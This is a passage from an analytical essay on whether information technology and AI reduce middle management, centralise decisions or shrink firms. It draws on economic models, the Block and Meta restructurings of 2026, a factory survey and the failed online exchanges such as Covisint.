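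In the 1980s many large American companies cut managers, and Leavitt and Whisler began to look right. One 1988 estimate credited information technology with eliminating almost a third of US middle management jobs. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf later found that large firms had lost layers of management near the top. Yet the total number of managers kept rising. *Rise of the managers* (2016), a newspaper item in Dawn drawn from the *Harvard Business Review*, reports that the number of US managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014. Hamel and Zanini, in *Bureaucracy*, compare this with growth of less than 40% in other occupations. By their count the United States had 18.5 million managers and supervisors and 5.3 million administrative support staff in 2014, or one person in these roles for every 4.7 other workers.

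The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series covers a narrower group, full-time employees in management occupations. Their number rose 57%, from 9.95 million in 2000 to 15.59 million in 2025. It fell from 11.2 million in 2008 to 10.7 million in 2010, during the financial crisis, and had passed its old level by 2012. It grew roughly 3% a year from 2010 but has slipped by about 1% since 2023. AI could be part of the reason, but so could anything else that made companies hire less. Levanon, analysing a different set of federal data, finds that clerical and sales jobs had fallen sharply by 2025 while much professional and managerial work grew faster.

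These figures somewhat overstate the growth of management, because many of the new managers have only a new title. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?*, which summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of census data, describes a steady decline in supervisors such as foremen since about 2000. Employers have renamed many of these jobs "manager", often without changing the pay or duties, to make them more attractive or to avoid paying overtime. The counts also include chief executives, so they don't show exactly what happened to middle managers. Even so, the 1958 forecast could be right about the economy as a whole only if relabelling had hidden an enormous fall in middle management.

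Companies may not have needed all the managers they hired. Hamel and Zanini regard much of the growth in management as waste, and estimate that American companies could do without 12.5 million managers and administrators if the rest copied the leanest firms. Their model is Nucor, a steel company with 23,000 employees and fewer than 100 people at head office. But Nucor consists of 90 autonomous units that set their own prices and develop their own products, so head office has relatively little to coordinate. A company whose units depend on one another constantly would find it harder to run with such a small head office.

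### Managers as relays

Drucker mocked the forecast of the 1950s but later made a very similar one. *The Coming of the New Organization* (Drucker, 1988) predicted that in twenty years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and no more than a third as many managers. Drucker argued that whole layers of managers neither made decisions nor led, but served as "relays" that boosted weak signals. One large defence contractor had traced who needed what information and found that perhaps 6 of its 14 layers existed only because nobody had asked that question before. In 2008, at the end of Drucker's twenty years, the United States had more managers than in 2000.

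Drucker's example of a flat organisation that worked without computers was the British civil service in India, which never had more than 1,000 members. Each district officer reported directly to the political secretary of the province, who had at least 100 officers under him. Once a month, every officer spent a whole day writing a report on what he had expected, what had happened and what he planned next, and the secretary wrote back with a full comment. With 100 officers, the secretary had about five reports to read and answer every working day.

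The arrangement worked because each officer had only four main tasks and his district hardly depended on anyone else's. When forestry, irrigation and public health services grew up, the government organised them separately, and they had almost no contact with the district officers. The flat structure survived because these new dependencies were left out of it, but Drucker noted that the officers became isolated from the activities that often mattered most to their districts.

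He drew a similar lesson from the symphony orchestra, where hundreds of musicians can follow one conductor with no managers in between because they all have the same score. He observed that a business has no score in advance and must write one as it operates.

### Block's world model

Jack Dorsey runs Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. In late February 2026 he laid off 40% of its staff. The following month he and Roelof Botha of Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in Block early on, published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay about what should replace the old structure. They describe hierarchy as a way to route information and trace it back to the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century of eighty men, and further groupings led up to a legion of about 5,000. At each level a commander collected news from below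 and passed orders down. Dorsey and Botha attribute this structure to a human limit, which is that one leader can manage only three to eight people. They think every reform since has tried to work around the trade-off between giving each leader more people and adding more layers, and that AI is the first technology able to remove it.

Their replacement is a "world model" of the company, which AI keeps up to date. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans already exist as records. AI can use these to work out what people are building, what is holding them up and where the money is going, and share this with anyone who needs it. A second model covers customers, built from the payments that pass through Block's products. Dorsey and Botha describe an "intelligence layer" on top of these models, which combines existing services to suit a particular customer.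 If a restaurant is heading for a seasonal shortage of cash, for example, the system might put together a short-term loan, adjust the repayments to match and offer it before the owner starts looking. When the system cannot put together what a customer needs, the failure goes on the list of things to build, which product managers used to draw up.

The company model, like Stein's system of 1959, is meant to keep everybody informed of everything relevant, but its technology is much better suited to the task. The systems men needed every manager to specify reports in advance and every program to agree on file formats, while a language model can read ordinary documents and answer questions that nobody foresaw. Hardware is no longer the obstacle, and AI can do the filtering and condensing that Ackoff wanted. It is therefore far more plausible now than in 1959 that a machine can do much of the relaying.

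Some of Ackoff's other objections still apply. People at Block will need to be able to tell when the model is wrong, or they will be in the same position as the managers with the $2 million stock system. An accurate shared picture also would not have saved the department store.

Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that other companies have tried to do without hierarchy. Spotify organised its staff into small cross-functional "squads" but, in their account, returned to more conventional management as it grew. Zappos, the online shoe shop, adopted Holacracy, a system that abolishes management titles, and lost many employees. Valve, a video game company with no formal hierarchy, found its model hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha conclude that large organisations go back to hierarchy because nothing else has routed information well enough.

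Dorsey and Botha's guess is reasonable, but they support it with only a sentence or so on each company. People may have left Zappos because they had lost a career ladder, or because nobody could settle their arguments, and a better information system would have fixed neither problem. Blaming a lack of technology requires evidence that these companies ran into trouble because people did not know what others were doing, and Dorsey and Botha offer none.

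### The rest of the manager's job

Besides relaying information, managers settle disputes, make decisions, check work, and train and encourage their staff. Dorsey and Botha accept that people will still do much of this, and divide it among three roles. Individual contributors are specialists who build and run one part of the system. A directly responsible individual is in charge, perhaps for 90 days, of a problem that cuts across teams, such as why a certain kind of merchant is leaving, and can draw people from the teams needed. Player-coaches still write code or design products, but also help the people around them develop. Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle managers.

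| Part of the manager's job | Who does it in Dorsey and Botha's plan |
|---|---|
| Knowing what people are doing and passing it on | The company world model |
| Keeping teams aligned | The company world model |
| Setting strategy and priorities across teams | Directly responsible individuals |
| Deciding how to do specialist work | Individual contributors |
| Developing people and their skills | Player-coaches |
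| Ethical, unfamiliar and very high-stakes decisions | People, with no particular role named |
| Choosing between two people who need the same team | Nobody named |
| Pay, promotion and dismissal | Nobody named |

The missing entries matter because the plan is likely to create disputes. Suppose one person has 90 days to stop merchants leaving and wants the lending team to offer easier loans. Another has 90 days to reduce losses on bad loans and wants the same team to tighten the rules. The world model can show each of them exactly what the other intends, but both have full authority to call on the team. Unless someone above them has already decided which goal comes first, somebody must choose between them. If Dorsey always makes that choice, he becomes the bottleneck, and if he appoints others to make it, they will be doing much of what middle managers did.

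A good enough AI could recommend an answer, and might well judge the two projects better than a busy executive. But the losing side still has to accept the decision. Staff accept a manager's decision partly because the company has given the manager the right to make it and some say over their pay and prospects. To give AI the same role, Block would have to give it the same authority. Dorsey and Botha do not propose that, and they leave the most serious decisions to people.

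Dorsey and Botha expect player-coaches to have time to build things and help others because they won't have to attend status meetings or negotiate priorities. But if the managers they replace spent more of their week on disputes and poor performance than on relaying information, player-coaches will either neglect the people or stop building.

### The cuts of 2026

Dorsey and Botha called Block's transition an early one and expected parts of it to break. Their essay describes a plan but reports no results, and it gives no figures for managers, spans or layers. In October, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, expected AI agents to appear on company organisation charts and had heard of a couple of companies that already listed them there. She said they would need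 context, information and goals, and that people would have to develop the agents over time. That amounts to a good deal of new supervisory work, though she did not say how many people it would take.

The size of the layoff alone does not show whether AI replaced managers, because a smaller company needs fewer managers anyway. The earlier example company, with 5,000 front-line workers and a span of 8, has about 714 managers in five layers. If it cut its front-line workforce by 40%, to 3,000, it would need about 428 managers in four layers, without any change in how people work. To show that AI had done the managers' work, Block would need to report more workers per manager, as Energy Inc. could, and show that the work had not suffered.

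Meta, the owner of Facebook, aimed its cuts at managers. In 2023 it asked many of them to take jobs without direct reports or leave, a process it called flattening. Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that the company went further in May 2026, when it laid off roughly 8,000 people, about 10% of its workforce, and scrapped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies. A disproportionate number of those laid off were managers. Meta also moved about 7,000 employees into a new division, Applied AI, which helps turn the company's AI research into products. Some of them were former managers who now had no direct reports.

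By September Meta was asking some of the non-managers in that division whether they would like to manage again, *Business Insider* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter. The move was voluntary and covered a single division, so it does not show that Meta has abandoned its flatter structure. But trouble with flattening is more surprising in this division, because its staff should be among the company's best-equipped users of AI. Its work also has many dependencies, because researchers and product teams have to agree on what to build and when. A new group of 7,000 people drawn from across a company would probably need a lot of coordination with or without AI.

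AI contributed to the cuts at Meta partly because it was expensive. Tronco reports that Meta wanted the savings to help pay for its investment in AI. Technology companies were expected to spend more than $730 billion on AI in 2026, and executives facing such spending would look for savings even if the software could not do any manager's job. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's account fits both companies well, since executives controlled the technology, had a reason to save money, and made cuts. It predicts much less change in organisations where middle managers choose their own AI tools, and their numbers could plausibly grow there.

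If AI has taken over the relaying, the remaining managers should be able to look after more people without strain. Fortune (2026) reported a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 75% of human resources leaders believed that managers were already overwhelmed by their expanding responsibilities. The survey collected opinions and did not measure managers' hours, and some of the strain may come from the change itself. But the result is what one would expect if companies had given managers more people to look after before AI had freed the time.

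## Which decisions move to head office and which to the front line

The number of managers in a company does not show who makes its decisions. A company with few managers may let its staff decide for themselves, or it may refer every question to a head office that answers quickly. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to return decisions to the top, while Dorsey and Botha want Block's specialists to decide how to do their own work.

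New technology has moved some decisions to head office and others to the front line. The telegraph reduced ambassadors such as Sir Horace Rumbold to carrying out instructions from home, whereas computers let nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses these two jobs to show why the two kinds of technology should be treated separately. Tools that make it easier to find things out let people decide more for themselves, while tools that make it easier to communicate let them leave more decisions to somebody else.

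### Knowing and asking

The argument rests on a model of hierarchy that Luis Garicano, one of the four economists, published in 2000. In the model, work consists of solving problems, and people can solve only those they have learnt to solve. Teaching everyone everything would be wasteful, so front-line workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones to a manager, whose greater knowledge then serves many people. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers prepare the documents and partners deal with the exceptions.

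The span of control then depends on how much of the manager's time the questions take. Suppose each worker meets one problem a week and can solve a share z of them. The remaining share, 1 − z, goes to the manager, and each question takes up a share h of the manager's week. With n workers, the manager's week is full when n × h × (1 − z) = 1, so the span is

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

If a question takes four hours of a manager's forty-hour week, h is 0.1. If workers solve half of their problems, z is 0.5 and the manager can look after 20 people. The company could raise this to 40 by training workers to solve three-quarters of their problems, or by installing a system that cuts each question to two hours. The organisation chart would look the same either way, but each worker would bring the manager half as many problems after the training as with the system.

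Workers are also likely to learn less under the new system, because training them to manage without asking is less worthwhile once asking is easy.

| | h | z | Span | Problems sent up, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20 | 50 |
| Workers learn more | 0.10 | 0.75 | 40 | 25 |
| Asking gets cheaper, workers know as much as before | 0.05 | 0.50 | 40 | 50 |
| Asking gets cheaper, workers learn less | 0.05 | 0.25 | 27 | 75 |
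| Asking gets cheaper, workers refer everything | 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

In the last row, the span has returned to its starting value, although communication is twice as fast and the manager now makes every difficult decision.

How far a firm should go down the table depends on a simple comparison. It should teach workers to handle one more kind of problem as long as

cost of learning it < how often it comes up × h × cost of the manager's time

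When communication takes less time, training workers to make decisions themselves saves less of their managers' time. Some training is therefore no longer worthwhile, and more decisions move up to managers. Each manager's span of control may widen or narrow, because managers get more questions but spend less time on each. When learning becomes easier, workers learn more, so decisions move down to them and the span widens.

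### A test on a thousand factories

Bloom and colleagues used a large survey of manufacturers to test these predictions. In the summer of 2006, a team of 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. The researchers matched about 950 of the firms, in the United States and seven European countries, to records of the software each used. A market research company had collected the records to sell to firms such as IBM and Cisco.

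The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided the tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

The researchers counted two kinds of software as information technology: enterprise resource planning (ERP), the company-wide software of the 1990s, and computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM). If a supplier has a fire, ERP shows a plant manager which customers' orders are at risk. CAD/CAM helps workers solve production problems. The researchers counted intranets as communication technology, and identified them from the data lines that firms leased to connect their sites.

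Comparing firms of similar size, industry, country and level of education gave these results.

| | Plant manager's authority | Workers' authority | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher by 0.19 standard deviations | | |
| CAD/CAM | | 10 percentage points more likely to set both pace and tasks | About 28% wider |
| Intranet | Lower by 0.19 standard deviations | 4 points less likely, which could be chance | No clear difference |

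The opposite signs in the first column are the strongest evidence for the theory. Both ERP and intranets should have given plant managers more authority if new technology mainly helped units coordinate with each other, and less if it mainly helped head office see what the units were doing. The CAD/CAM results are less reliable because only about 3% of the sample, or some twenty firms, had the software.

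Authority might also have influenced the choice of technology, since firms that already ran everything from head office could have been keener to install intranets. The researchers therefore looked for something that affected the cost of intranets but had no other obvious bearing on who decided what, and chose the price of a leased line. Lines cost much more in Poland than in Sweden because governments had opened their telephone markets to competition at different speeds. Those countries differ in many other ways too, so the researchers checked whether the price mattered more in industries that relied heavily on intranets. They found that it did, and that where lines were expensive, these industries had fewer intranets and their plant managers had more authority.

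The ERP analysis used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP has its headquarters. Firms farther away were less likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had less authority. Distance predicted the use of SAP's product but not of its competitors' products, which suggests that distance was not just a proxy for general differences between regions.

These methods give stronger evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The estimated effect of intranets was about fifteen times as large as in the simple comparison, and that of ERP about ten times. Errors in measuring the technology could explain part of the gap, but such jumps are also common when the outside factor has only a weak influence on what firms buy. Bloom and colleagues say their first-stage results, which measure that influence, are weaker than they would like.

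The simple estimates imply that if ERP spread by 60%, roughly the gap in computing investment between Europe and the United States, the average plant manager's authority would rise by 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues call this substantial because the share of graduates would have to rise by 38% to have the same effect, but few plant managers would notice the change.

### Fewer layers and a stronger centre

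The factory study covers the lower part of the hierarchy. Rajan and Wulf had studied the upper part in about 300 large American companies between 1986 and 1999. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat*, more executives came to report directly to the chief executive, and the average number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell from 1.58 to 1.15.

Removing layers of management may leave those below with less freedom, because some decisions seem to move up to head office. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012) found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* that the number of managers reporting to the chief executive had doubled since the mid-1980s. Most of the growth came from functional managers, who run one activity, such as finance or marketing, across the whole company. A division head who once chose her own advertising would now have to agree it with a chief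 marketing officer at head office. Companies that invested more in information technology had more functional managers in administrative fields such as finance and law.

Wulf summed up this research in the *California Management Review* in 2012, concluding that flattened firms often had more control and decision-making at the top. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, cites it against the belief that computers and global competition have made corporate hierarchies obsolete. Klein argues that these changes affect the cost of working inside a firm as well as the cost of dealing with outsiders, so theory alone cannot predict how they will change a firm's size or structure. Both of Wulf's studies concern the most senior ranks of large companies, so they don't show what happened further down.

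Some newer communication tools do not fit the pattern. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examines firms that adopted shared software for organising work. Compared with other firms, adopters later hired fewer managers per worker and more often advertised for managers who could work in decentralised settings. The paper attributes this to staff needing less supervision, not to managers becoming able to supervise more. In Garicano's terms, z rose. A shared task list lets people look up what they would otherwise have asked, so it can work as information technology even though firms buy it for communication.

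### AI that works alone and AI that advises

AI also makes it easier both to acquire knowledge and to send decisions up. An assistant that explains contract terms to a sales representative does the first, and one that condenses forty plants' reports for a director does the second. Suppose AI halves both the cost of teaching workers and the time a manager spends on each question. The two changes cancel out in the comparison above, so workers solve the same share of problems as before, and the span of control doubles from 20 to 40 workers per manager. Decisions move up or down only if teaching costs and managers' time per question fall by different proportions.

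Unlike ERP or an intranet, AI can also do the work itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds this possibility to Garicano's model. In the model, less knowledgeable people are workers, and more knowledgeable people are "solvers" who help them. AI agents all have the same knowledge, and firms can run as many copies as they have computing power for. An autonomous AI can do a worker's job or a solver's, but a non-autonomous one can only give advice.

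An autonomous AI's effect on people's jobs depends on how many problems it can solve. If it can solve as many as a typical worker, it takes over routine work, and more people become solvers. If it can solve as many as a typical solver, it takes over much of the advising, and some solvers go back to routine work. Ide and Talamàs illustrate this with an economy where knowledge is spread evenly and each question takes half of a solver's time. Their equations imply that 24% of people are solvers before AI. An AI that can solve 42.5% of problems raises this share to about 47%, and one that can solve 85% lowers it to 15% at most.

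The least knowledgeable people do worse under the weaker autonomous AI, partly because the best experts leave to supervise AI agents and the remaining workers must get help from someone less expert. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banks, where Beane and Anthony found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved the juniors. In the same example economy, the least knowledgeable person would earn the following, counting one solved problem as 1.

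| | AI solves 42.5% of problems | AI solves 85% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autonomous AI | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| AI that only advises | 0.43 | 0.85 |

The most knowledgeable person's income rises from 1.58 to 2.00 with either autonomous AI. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would give up some output for more equality.

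Ide and Talamàs think the model can explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. An AI assistant at a customer support centre helped the less skilled staff most, as the model predicts for AI that advises. But after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, advertisements for junior office jobs fell while those for executives rose, as the model predicts for basic AI that does the work. Employers had other reasons to cut junior hiring at that time, so the advertisements are weak evidence. Neither finding shows who made the decisions or how many people each manager had.

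One of the model's strong assumptions is that there is always more work than people and machines can do. Ide and Talamàs show that if there were more computing power than work for it to do, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be unemployed.

The model also assumes that everybody knows when they are stuck and asks for help, which matters more for spans. AI agents often give a wrong answer without noticing. If an agent solves 85% of its problems and refers every failure to its manager, the formula gives a span of about 67 agents with h at 0.1. If it notices only half of its failures, the manager gets half as many questions and could apparently look after 133 agents, but 7.5% of the finished work is wrong. If the manager then checks every job that an agent reports as finished, and each check takes a fifth as long as answering a question, the span falls to about 30. A company that counted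 agents per manager without measuring errors would conclude that the least reliable arrangement was the most efficient.

### Head office and local knowledge

In Garicano's model, managers can learn anything their workers know. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge never reaches the centre. A local trader knows about a half-empty lorry or some surplus stock, and these facts would be out of date by the time anyone could report them. Hayek was attacking the central planning of whole economies, but his argument applies to any large firm and implies that the person on the spot should decide.

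Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI able to do all the mental work people can would undermine the case for leaving decisions to local people. It could turn much of what they know into data that head office can use, and it could process far more data than any group of executives.

They use the example of a café chain. If a local manager owns her café, the effort she puts into learning the neighbourhood's tastes pays off even if she falls out with the chain. If head office owns it, she has less reason to make the effort. Against this, head office can coordinate all the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the gain from coordination λ, the number of times more that a manager's effort yields when head office directs the cafés together. They call the share of that yield which she could achieve alone α. As long as her knowledge cannot leave her head,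 local ownership is always better in their model. Once it can, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of cafés and K is the number that head office can keep track of. With 100 cafés and α at 0.1, a head office that can follow only ten of them needs a λ above 11. If AI lets it follow all 100, a λ of just over 1.1 is enough. Central ownership can also win below these thresholds, so the formula shows how AI shifts the balance and does not mark the exact point where it tips.

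Retail chains moved decisions to head office long before AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each store when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to give away samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

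Mrs. Fields also shows how easily software can blur the distinction that Bloom and colleagues drew. A shop computer that shows the manager the morning's sales helps her decide what to bake, but if it tells her what to bake, head office has made the decision. An AI assistant can work either way, depending on whether its instructions leave the choice to the manager, so a company can give every employee an expert adviser and still centralise its decisions.

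Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is mostly about market share. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%, and industries that spent heavily on computing became more concentrated. This is consistent with the theory, but a chain can grow while its store managers keep their authority. The figures also largely predate the AI in question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing directly whether firms that adopt AI centralise decisions.

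In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI can collect knowledge that, in Hayek's words, "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Till receipts, for example, record every tub of ice cream sold, but not the flavour that a customer wanted and the shop did not stock. A shopkeeper might hear about it in conversation. AI could too, if somebody recorded the conversation or if it talked to customers itself, so this kind of knowledge is easier to collect than it was. Knowledge of events that nobody has thought to record is still the hardest to collect.

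Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. People still handle some rare cases better than machines do, such as unusual medical scans. A signal takes about 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act alone, and some trading and military systems have to react within milliseconds. Laws may also require a human decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

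The economist Avi Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, questions where the hard-to-transfer knowledge is. In a franchise, much of it is at head office, among the people who understand marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a written manual. AI that made expertise easy to copy could then give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock control that only a chain could afford before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their model but think the gains from coordination would usually still favour the centre. Goldfarb answers that a platform such as Shopify, which provides payments and logistics to online shops, can supply much of the coordination while each owner keeps making the business decisions. That depends on AI being widely available, and Goldfarb sees little reason to expect head offices to keep it to themselves,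 since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

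## Whether cheap coordination makes firms smaller

A shop owner who relies on Shopify buys from another company much of what a chain's head office would give a branch. Technology can therefore change how much of its work a firm does itself rather than buys, as well as move decisions up or down inside the firm. For forty years the usual forecast has been that cheaper coordination would lead firms to buy more and shrink.

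### Where a firm stops growing

The forecast rests on Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it, not because a price changed, although economists of his day described production as guided by prices. An explanation of firms therefore has to account for why anyone needs managers if prices can organise production, and why one giant firm does not produce everything if managers do it better.

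Coase's answer to the first puzzle was that markets have transaction costs, since a buyer has to find prices and agree a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer does not yet know what she will need. He expected this to matter more for labour than for goods, because a buyer can usually specify the main features of goods in advance.

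His answer to the second puzzle was that running a firm also has costs. Each extra task tends to be harder to organise than the last, particularly if the work is varied or spread over many places, and managers make more mistakes in allocating people and money. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

Suppose searching and contracting for any task on the market costs £100, while organising tasks inside the firm costs £5 for the first, £10 for the second and so on. The twentieth task costs £100 to organise, so the firm stops adding tasks there. In general, if the market cost is m and the inside cost starts at k and rises by k with each task, the firm does m/k tasks itself.

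| What a new tool does | Market cost per task | Inside cost of the nth task | Tasks the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | £100 | £5 × n | 20 |
| Halves market costs | £50 | £5 × n | 10 |
| Halves inside costs | £100 | £2.50 × n | 40 |
| Halves both | £50 | £2.50 × n | 20 |
| Cuts market costs by 60% and inside costs by 40% | £40 | £3 × n | 13 |
| Cuts market costs by 40% and inside costs by 60% | £60 | £2 × n | 30 |

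Almost any communication tool lowers both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm, so its effect on firm size depends on which cost falls more. Coase expected the telephone and telegraph to enlarge firms, but he added in a footnote that most inventions change both costs, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using the market by more.

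### The forecast of electronic markets

Fifty years later, Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin of MIT predicted that the cost of using markets would fall further than the cost of coordinating within firms, causing an overall shift from firms to markets. Their 1987 article became the most cited in the field of information systems. In a summary presented the year before, *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986), they called the shift their "most surprising prediction".

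Their argument adds the cost of production to Coase's costs. An outside specialist serves many buyers and can keep its machines busy, so it usually produces more cheaply than a firm's own department. But the buyer has to gather information on many suppliers and guard against dishonest ones, so buying costs more to coordinate. Suppose a part costs £100 to make in-house plus £10 to coordinate, while an outside supplier charges £90 and coordination costs £30. The firm makes the part itself, for £110 instead of £120. If computers halve both coordination costs, each option costs £105. If both coordination costs then fall further by the same proportion, buying becomes cheaper. On this reasoning markets gain even if computers help firms and markets equally, because markets are worse only at coordination.

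Some products are harder to buy on a market than others. One reason is asset specificity, the degree to which something is useful only to a particular buyer, as with a machine tool built for one factory. Another is the amount of information needed to describe the product. Malone and colleagues expected technology to ease both problems, since flexible machinery would make customised goods cheaper and computer networks would carry complicated descriptions. They still expected firms to coordinate closely with a single supplier or department when a product remained very complex and specialised.

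Airlines were their main example. United's first reservation system let travel agents book only United flights. American Airlines countered with a system that covered every airline but listed American's flights first, and United soon did the same. Competitors and regulators eventually forced both to remove the bias. Over the same period, travel agents' share of bookings rose from 35% to 70%. Airlines were a favourable case, though, because a seat on a flight is about the easiest product to describe and is equally useful to thousands of people.

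Yates (1986) had already used the same two characteristics, in *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*, to explain what the telegraph did to American business. Yates observes that the telegraph helped to create national markets in company shares and wheat, which are standard and simple to describe. Fresh meat is specific to a time because it spoils unless it reaches the right buyer quickly. The Chicago meatpackers Swift and Armour took over their own distribution and used the telegraph to manage it.

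Yates's history also gave a reason to doubt the forecast. The telegraph made each message cheaper, which favoured markets, but it also joined local markets into national ones. As a market grows, a buyer who wants to compare every supplier has to communicate much more, while communication within a firm grows more slowly. Yates concluded that the influences favouring firms had been stronger. By the end of the century, markets handled more transactions than ever, yet firms coordinated a larger share of the economy than before.

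By 1993 the forecast had become bolder. Elon University's database of predictions records a *Fortune* article about online trade in which John Hagel, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, predicted "a widespread disintegration of U.S. business". According to the article, the cost of dealing with other companies had pushed firms into vertical integration, or doing successive stages of production themselves instead of buying them from others. The article predicted that these firms would break up once those costs fell.

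### Early support

The first large test supported the forecast. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), which Malone wrote with Erik Brynjolfsson, Vijay Gurbaxani and Ajit Kambil, compared American industries' investment in information technology between 1976 and 1989 with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Average firm size fell after industries invested, with the largest drop two to three years later. The delay makes it less likely that small firms buying more computers explains the result. But industry averages cannot show what happened inside any one firm, and they can fall because large firms hand work to suppliers, machines replace staff or many small firms open.

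A later study by Lorin Hitt tested the mechanism more directly. It followed 549 large listed companies and found that those using more information technology became markedly less vertically integrated. But it measured integration by the industries in which a company owned businesses, and a company can own a parts maker without buying many parts from it.

### The exchanges that failed

At the end of the 1990s investors acted on the forecast by opening online exchanges where businesses could buy supplies from each other. In February 2000 General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler announced the most ambitious one, Covisint. *Compuware agrees to buy ailing Covisint* (Waters, 2004) reports that the carmakers predicted it would handle $240 billion of parts a year and earn $5 billion in revenue.

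According to Covisint's own timeline, it held its first live transactions in October 2000 and had more than 76,000 members by January 2003. Membership did not lead to much trade. MHL News' *Technology marketplace shifts into overdrive* reported that in December 2003 the company announced the sale of its auction business, which brought in roughly 70% of its revenue. Two months later, the software company Compuware agreed to buy most of the rest. Compuware's chief executive, Peter Karmanos, expected those services to bring in a little over $20 million the following year.

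Karmanos thought the founders had misjudged how much suppliers distrusted auctions. MHL News likewise blamed suppliers' fear that auctions would turn their products into commodities, chosen on price alone. Suppliers also had to trust a market owned by their largest customers, the carmakers. Covisint could make it cheaper to find a supplier and request a quote, but suppliers stood to lose when buyers could easily compare their prices.

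Most other exchanges failed too. CFO magazine cited a Wharton business school study in which only 43% of the 1,500 independent exchanges open in April 2000 were still in business in July 2002. Knowledge at Wharton's *Surviving the Shakeout* reports a projected fall in the number of exchanges from 1,520 in 2001 to 180 in 2003. These failures alone do not refute the forecast. *Shakeouts in Digital Markets* (Day and Fein, 2012) describes a pattern found in every fast-growing market, in which too many companies enter and more than 80% then fail or sell out. The personal computer and car industries survived similar shakeouts.

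According to CFO magazine, companies had come to expect savings of 10% to 20% on materials bought through online exchanges, instead of the 40% to 50% that enthusiasts had promised. Some had hoped an exchange would sort out their purchasing, but found they had to get it in order before they could use one. The exchanges that survived tended to specialise. ForgeFinder, for example, linked makers of forged metal parts with buyers and expected to have nearly 700 participants within a year.

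### The forecast after twenty years

In 2007 a conference on information systems held a debate on the forecast, with Malone and Benjamin among the speakers. Weber and van Heck (2007), introducing the debate in *Electronic Markets*, called the evidence mixed. Outsourcing of office work had grown, and so had marketplaces such as eBay and the freelancing site eLance. But many firms had become more vertically integrated, and many buyers had settled into close partnerships with their suppliers. Unbiased online markets were also rare, although the airline example had suggested that bias would disappear.

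*Electronic Markets Hypothesis Redux*, a reassessment written at about the same time, finds that the forecast held up well for consumers, who now compare flights, mortgages and houses online, but less well for companies, which care about quality, flexibility and quick responses as well as price. A contract can fix the price, volume and delivery date, but it is hard to specify how helpful a supplier should be when something goes wrong, and harder still to enforce that. Companies learn how helpful their suppliers are over years of dealing with them, so switching to a slightly cheaper new supplier may not be worthwhile. Joining an exchange also meant paying for software and training, and buyers learned little there about a new supplier's reputation.

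The same article points out that consumers hardly ever choose between making a product and buying it. Someone who wants a television, for example, has to buy one. The success of online shopping is therefore good evidence about Malone and colleagues' prediction of electronic markets, but it tells us very little about the size of firms.

### Large firms gain more from cheaper computing

From the 1990s, market shares moved in the opposite direction to Hagel's forecast. In France, large firms took sales from small ones, and Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) argue in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* that cheaper computing was an important cause.

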